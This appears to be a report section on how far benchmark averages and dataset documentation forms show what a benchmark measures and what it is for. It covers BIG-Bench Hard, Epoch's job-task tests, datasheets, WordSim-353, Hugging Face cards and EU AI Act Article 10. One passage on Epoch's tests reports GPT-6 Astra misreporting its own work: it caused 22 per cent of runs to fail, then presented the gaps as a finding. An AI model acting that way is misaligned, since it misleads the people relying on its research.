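| B | small | 38 | 42 |
| C | large | 82 | 78 |
| D | large | 78 | 82 |

Between models of the same size, the one that is better at arithmetic is worse at translation. Arithmetic and translation still correlate at 0.98 across all four models, which looks like strong evidence of a general ability. The average score correctly ranks both large models above both small ones, but it is exactly 80 for both C and D, so a translation agency can't use it to choose between them.

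Kearns proposes a model with three levels. A language model's size affects its abilities, its abilities affect its scores, and each score also contains some error caused by the benchmark itself, for example by a few wrong gold answers or an odd format. In the example, size would account for the 40-point gap between small and large models. C's four-point lead over D in arithmetic could reflect a real difference in ability or just error from that one test. A real difference would be more likely if C also led on several other arithmetic tests.

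Kearns tried this on a large set of published results for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models. The three-level model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for the number of assumptions each method makes, and the dominant general factor disappeared. The three-level model also predicted scores on tasks left out of the calculation better than the computer scientists' method did.

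So general ability, as these studies measured it, may largely reflect model size. That weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. The overall score is still a good guide for choosing between a small old model and a large new one, because buyers don't care why one model is better at everything. It is less useful when the candidates are all large and recent, as they are for many buyers. Similarly, the embedding leaderboard's average predicted search performance well across all 31 models but poorly among the top ten.

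The predictions in the thesis are also of benchmark scores, which are an imperfect measure of performance in a job. Kearns hopes that combining many separate measurements will cancel out the faults of single benchmarks. This should work for faults that differ between benchmarks, such as wrong gold answers, but it won't work for an assumption that most of them share. If nearly all medical benchmarks supply the important facts about the patient, averaging fifty of them doesn't measure whether a model would ask for those facts if they were missing.

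### Two leading models on Epoch's own work

Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even within the index, the ranking of models can depend on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

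Epoch's staff also tested models on tasks from their own jobs. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models did 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project and drafting a short article. The graders used the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100 per cent meant that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

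GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both averaged 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In another, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still made a cluttered chart.

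So in October the index was a fair guide to how the two leaders compared, but 11 tasks are too few to show that they were equally good. If the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. One model could then be as much as 15 points better than the other and still get the same average score.

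An overall ranking based on practical work can also hide differences between fields. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but found it bad at software engineering. A software company that relied on the overall ranking could therefore pick the wrong model.

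Kan and colleagues are unusually open about their purpose, which is to track the most advanced models in the fields where those models are worth their high price. They left out government and real estate for that reason, so a town council can see that the ranking wasn't made for it.

A general factor, however strong, also shows only how the models rank, not whether the best one is good enough for a buyer. In November, Hong (2026) reported a new round of Epoch's tests in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test with real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps. Human judges compared each result with the work of a paid professional and decided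 whether a client would accept it. Claude Fable 5's work was acceptable in 15.8 per cent of the projects, the highest rate of any model tested up to then and nearly twice that of the runner-up.

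## Documenting what a dataset is for

When Bean and colleagues reviewed their 445 benchmarks, they had to rely on what the builders had written. People who use a benchmark's scores must do the same, but many builders never write down the use they had in mind. Since 2018, researchers have designed several forms for builders to fill in when they release a dataset. Many of the questions are about privacy, licences or file formats, but the answers to a few would reveal a hidden purpose.

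### Data statements and datasheets

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) presents a form, called a data statement, for describing collections of text and speech. In the first item, builders explain which texts they included and "what were the goals in selecting texts". Other items cover the variety of language, the people who wrote or spoke the texts, the intended audience, and the people who labelled the texts. Builders who reuse older datasets also attach the data statements for those datasets. Bender and Friedman want every paper that uses a dataset to include a summary of its data statement in 60 to 100 words, so that readers see the main points without looking up the full statement.

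They tried the form on the hate-speech tweets of Talat and Hovy, with help from the people who had collected them. The collectors had searched Twitter for contentious terms, and got their first terms by asking in feminist Facebook groups. For some of the labels, they chose expert raters based on the raters' attitudes towards intersectional feminism. A website with its own hate-speech policy would learn from this to check the labels before using them.

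The form has no item for the raters' instructions. Bender and Friedman say that papers presenting a new dataset usually describe the annotation carefully, but that papers reusing one give less detail. They cite two surveys of conference papers in which between 33 and 81 per cent of the papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet that gives its test results and recommended uses. The paper provides questions for each stage in the life of a dataset, starting with "For what purpose was the dataset created?" A later one is "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" The researchers added the section on uses after the first draft, while testing the questions with colleagues and with product teams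 at two technology companies. They want builders to read all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan is still easy to change.

In the dental practice, the receptionist would have written that the messages came from last month's office hours and that the purpose was to sort the morning queue. Those two answers would have warned the dentist on call, even if the receptionist had never thought of a night alarm.

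The datasheet form also has no prompt for the exact wording of the instructions given to raters, though it has one for any notice that builders gave to people whose data they collected. The wording of instructions matters because different instructions changed the ratings of the WordSim pairs and the labels that Röttger's raters chose.

*Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) includes a template for builders to fill in at the planning stage, before the data exist. They list intended and non-intended uses in separate fields, and record whose needs they considered and how they resolved any conflicts.

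### Forms made for benchmarks

A datasheet describes the data but not the scoring rule, so researchers have designed other forms for benchmarks. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes a card with fields for the goal, the audience, the limitations, the meaning of the score, and out-of-scope uses, which it defines as "applications or interpretations that misrepresent the benchmark".

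One of their example cards describes BBQ, a test of social bias in models that answer questions. The limitations entry usefully warns that BBQ covers only some kinds of bias and only US English. The entry for out-of-scope uses is "Deploying models without addressing biases", which is advice about models and doesn't identify the conclusions a BBQ score can't support. A better entry might warn that a good score on short questions is weak evidence that a model would treat job applicants fairly.

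*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) sets out 46 criteria for a good benchmark and grades 24 benchmarks on them. Two of the criteria are that the builders describe use cases or typical users, and that they explain how people should and shouldn't interpret or use the score. Each criterion is worth up to 15 points, and an average of 10 counts as reasonably good.

All the criteria have equal weight, so these two make little difference to the grade. They belong to a group of 14 about a benchmark's design. A builder who fully met the other 12 and ignored both of these would still average

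12 × 15 / 14 = 12.9

for design, comfortably above 10 and above the 10.7 that the 24 benchmarks averaged. Reuel and colleagues warn that their assessment isn't enough to show whether a benchmark suits a concrete use.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a 27-question form developed at Meta, deals with purpose more directly. It distinguishes four reasons for testing a model: to improve it during development, to choose between it and others, to check that it is ready for use, and to advance research. This distinction would have helped the dental practice. It needs a fair comparison on the same messages to choose between two programs, but it needs a test with many examples of rare emergencies to decide whether to switch one on at night.

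But these four reasons describe the decision someone has to make, not the job the tool will do. A thesaurus publisher and a search company may both be choosing between sets of word vectors, but they need different word lists.

In *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that forms and checklists take too much effort and that few people have adopted them. They leave most of the filling-in to software, which collects what is already public about a benchmark and its results, partly by using a language model to extract details from papers and repositories. The system then shows researchers and policymakers different views of the same record. Across 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had only 10.7 per cent of the documentation the system looks for. Software like this can't recover a dataset's purpose if nobody wrote it down.

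### A datasheet for WordSim-353

WordSim-353 came out 16 years before the first draft of the datasheet form, but the search company's papers, the instruction sheet and Gabrilovich's web page contain enough information to fill in its sections on purpose, collection and use.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did the builders create it? | To decide how much weight to give two measures of how closely words are connected, in a tool that adds keywords to web searches and reorders the results |
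| Who were they? | Engineers working on a commercial search tool |
| What do the labels mean? | Average ratings of relatedness, from 0 for unrelated words to 10 for very closely related or identical ones |
| How did they collect the ratings? | 13 people rated 153 pairs and 16 people rated the other 200; all had near-native English, and the instructions told them to treat antonyms as similar |
| Where did the pairs come from? | 30 came from a 1991 study by Miller and Charles, with new ratings; the origin of the rest is unclear |
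| What else could people use it for? | Testing other measures of relatedness, such as one that sorts texts by topic |
| What shouldn't people use it for? | Testing whether a tool can tell synonyms from words that only share a topic |

The last answer benefits from hindsight, since the engineers had no particular reason to think about thesauruses in 2002. They could have given the third and fourth answers without hindsight, and a thesaurus publisher could have worked out the last one from those two.

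### Which misreadings it would have prevented

The most common mistake was to treat the list as a test of similarity. The datasheet would have helped most here, by directly warning any developer who read it. But much of the datasheet's information was already on Gabrilovich's page, and the exact instructions are in a text file that comes with the download.

Some early users understood the ratings. Two papers listed on the page, from 2006 and 2007, have "semantic relatedness" in their titles, and Gabrilovich co-wrote the second. Yet *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* classed the list under semantic similarity in 2025. By then the page also linked to the version that Agirre and colleagues had split into similarity and relatedness. A name such as WordRelatedness-353 would probably have helped more than a datasheet, because people see the name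 even if they never open the documentation.

Two problems led people to believe that software had almost matched humans at judging similarity. The raters hadn't been judging similarity, and the usual figure for human agreement was too low a target. The datasheet would have revealed only the first problem.

A datasheet written in 2002 couldn't have included a warning against using the list to choose word vectors for a tagger, because Chiu and colleagues didn't publish their experiment until 2016. The maintainer could have added one later, and the form includes a question about whether anyone will update the dataset. The datasheet also wouldn't have stopped developers from acting on a tiny lead, because the form covers errors and noise in the data but not how large a difference between two scores has to be before it means anything.

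### How often researchers borrow datasets

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how often researchers test their methods on a dataset made for another task. They took a large public catalogue of machine-learning papers and divided the papers among 133 broad tasks, such as sentiment analysis. For each task they calculated

borrowed share = papers using datasets from other tasks / (papers using datasets from other tasks + papers using datasets made for this task)

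The median rate of borrowing datasets from other tasks was 57.8 per cent over all tasks, 71.9 per cent for computer vision and 27.4 per cent for language. In image generation, only 7.49 per cent of the papers used datasets made for generating images. Koch and colleagues suggest that language researchers may borrow less because text is easier to obtain and label.

The 27.4 per cent probably leaves out most mismatches of the kind that affected WordSim-353, because a use doesn't count as borrowing when the dataset's original task and the new task have the same name. A thesaurus publisher who tests a tool on WordSim-353 is using a word-similarity dataset for word similarity, at least by its label. Likewise, if a forum trains its moderation software on raters' personal reactions, it is using a hate-speech dataset to detect hate speech.

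Koch and colleagues stress that sharing datasets between tasks isn't necessarily a problem and has helped researchers improve their methods. Some researchers add new labels to an old dataset to suit the new task, while others use it unchanged, and the catalogue doesn't separate the two.

### What builders write on dataset cards

Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, gives builders a template for a short description called a dataset card. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the site in March 2023. About 10,000 had no card, 6,578 had an empty one, and 7,433 had a card with some text. The datasets with text in their cards accounted for 95 per cent of downloads.

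The template has five sections. Builders had filled in all five for 86 of the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, but for only 7.9 per cent of those that nobody had downloaded. Even among the top 100, the section meant for social impact, biases and other limitations, "Considerations for Using the Data", made up just 2.1 per cent of the text.

Builders may still state the purpose in other parts of the template where it belongs, such as the summary and "Curation Rationale". But the template has no heading for unsuitable uses, and builders write little in the section where a warning would fit best. In a third of the cards, builders had added their own section on usage, often with practical details such as how to download the files. Five people rated a sample of 150 cards on seven aspects. Guidance on use scored lowest, at 1.14 out of 5, while the description of the dataset scored 2.92.

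Efforts to improve documentation could start with the 82 datasets, about 0.3 per cent of the total, that accounted for 80 per cent of all downloads. Bender and Friedman point out that people can write data statements for older datasets and publish them on project web pages. Doing this well for 82 datasets would be manageable, though the statements wouldn't reach people who see only a score on a leaderboard.

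### Whether documentation changes decisions

There is little evidence on whether documenting a dataset's intended use helps people choose datasets. Yang and colleagues trained BERT to predict a dataset's downloads from its card. When they deleted the usage section from cards that had one, the predicted downloads fell by 1.85 per cent, but no user saw the shortened cards. Popular datasets may simply have better cards because their builders have more time and help. More downloads also wouldn't mean that people chose better, since a good warning should put some people off.

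Sokol and colleagues interviewed potential benchmark users and showed them example cards. They report that the cards make it easier to tell similar benchmarks apart. They also generated cards automatically for existing benchmarks and asked the original builders to correct them, and the builders liked the format. Interviews can show that people find a card clear, but not that it would change which benchmark they choose.

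Researchers could easily test directly whether datasheets affect which tool developers choose. They could give developers the WordSim-353 and SimLex-999 scores of several tools, ask them to choose one for a thesaurus, and show the datasheets to only half of the developers. If both groups chose the tool with the best WordSim-353 score equally often, the datasheets would have made no difference to that decision.

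### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will apply to high-risk AI systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Under paragraph 2(d) of the amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers' practices for managing data must cover "the formulation of assumptions", in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This applies to test data as well as training data. For systems that don't involve training a model, the article covers only the test data.

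A developer might test its screening software on records of which applicants a company hired. Those records show whom earlier managers preferred, but the developer may assume they show who would do the job well. Once the developer writes that assumption down, a reviewer can ask for evidence, such as how well the hired applicants went on to perform.

Other requirements in the article also depend on how the system will be used. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, and must reflect the setting where people will use it. Messages sent during office hours would be hard to defend as the only test data for a high-risk system that works at night. Developers must also consider why the data was originally collected, but the article mentions this only for personal data.

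Article 10 applies only to the data behind high-risk systems, so someone who publishes a benchmark without making such a system has no duty under it. Most thesauruses and grammar checkers are also exempt. The article doesn't itself require developers to publish their assumptions, so customers may never see them.

These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in eight high-risk categories. The remaining high-risk systems have until August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the whole act takes effect. The amendments did not change the wording about assumptions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems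 excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

### Uses that builders can't foresee

Gebru and colleagues concede that builders can't anticipate every use or misuse of a dataset. The tagging experiment supports this. A list of forbidden uses will always be incomplete, and some readers may assume that any use not listed is allowed.

But the most useful answers require no foresight. The search company's engineers could record that their raters had judged relatedness and counted *hot* and *cold* as similar without imagining a thesaurus. Someone with a new use in mind can compare it with that record. Bender and Friedman expect users to do this for each project, even with a well-known dataset. They accept an imperfect fit as long as users examine it and report any limitations.

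### Filling in forms by rote

The 6,578 empty cards on Hugging Face suggest that many people treat documentation as a formality. Requiring a field doesn't guarantee a useful answer, as the out-of-scope entry for BBQ shows. Companies also have reasons to stay vague. A datasheet takes time to write and may expose them to legal risks or reveal trade secrets.

Grading a dataset's statement of purpose doesn't necessarily help. A scorecard in *AI Data Development* (2025) gives a dataset 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. WordSim-353 would probably get the point because Gabrilovich's page clearly offers it for testing measures of "semantic similarity", even though that description is misleading.

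Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that builders could raise their BetterBench grades by meeting only the easy criteria. They reply that the result would still be better than a benchmark that meets none. This is convincing for criteria such as a contact address or code comments. It is less convincing for a statement of purpose, because a careless one can mislead people who might otherwise have asked what the benchmark is for.

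Gebru and colleagues try to prevent routine answers by wording their questions to discourage a plain yes or no. They also oppose automating the form, since they want builders to reflect on their choices while they can still change them. This conflicts with *Evaluation Cards*, which relies on automation because people haven't filled in the earlier forms. The two approaches can be partly combined. Software can copy a dataset's size, licence and language, which leaves the builder with a few questions that only a person involved can answer, such as what the raters were told and who was going to use the results.

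### Who has to read the documentation

Documentation can also shift responsibility to users. Once a builder has listed a dataset's limitations, any misuse looks like the fault of a user who didn't read them. Yet users may be less able than the builder to judge those limitations. Gebru and colleagues note that accidental misuse becomes more likely when developers aren't experts in machine learning or in the field where they apply it.

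Reading every datasheet may not be realistic. In 2022, the English part of the embedding leaderboard averaged scores across 56 datasets. At ten minutes per datasheet, a buyer would need more than nine hours to learn what the average measures.

Builders can't fully document what a dataset is for, because they don't know which errors would matter to each user. Karlgren accepts this and asks users to take responsibility for the assumptions behind their tools. But builders choose the dataset's name, and the people who run leaderboards choose what appears beside the score. Those who run leaderboards could add a sentence there about what the raters judged and for what purpose, which a buyer could read in a few seconds. Bender and Friedman's short data statements give similar information to readers of research papers.

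The AI Act gives the duty to the company that develops a high-risk system. That company is a user of the dataset, but unlike a job applicant whom the software rejects, it knows what the system is for and can pay for a better test if the existing data don't fit.
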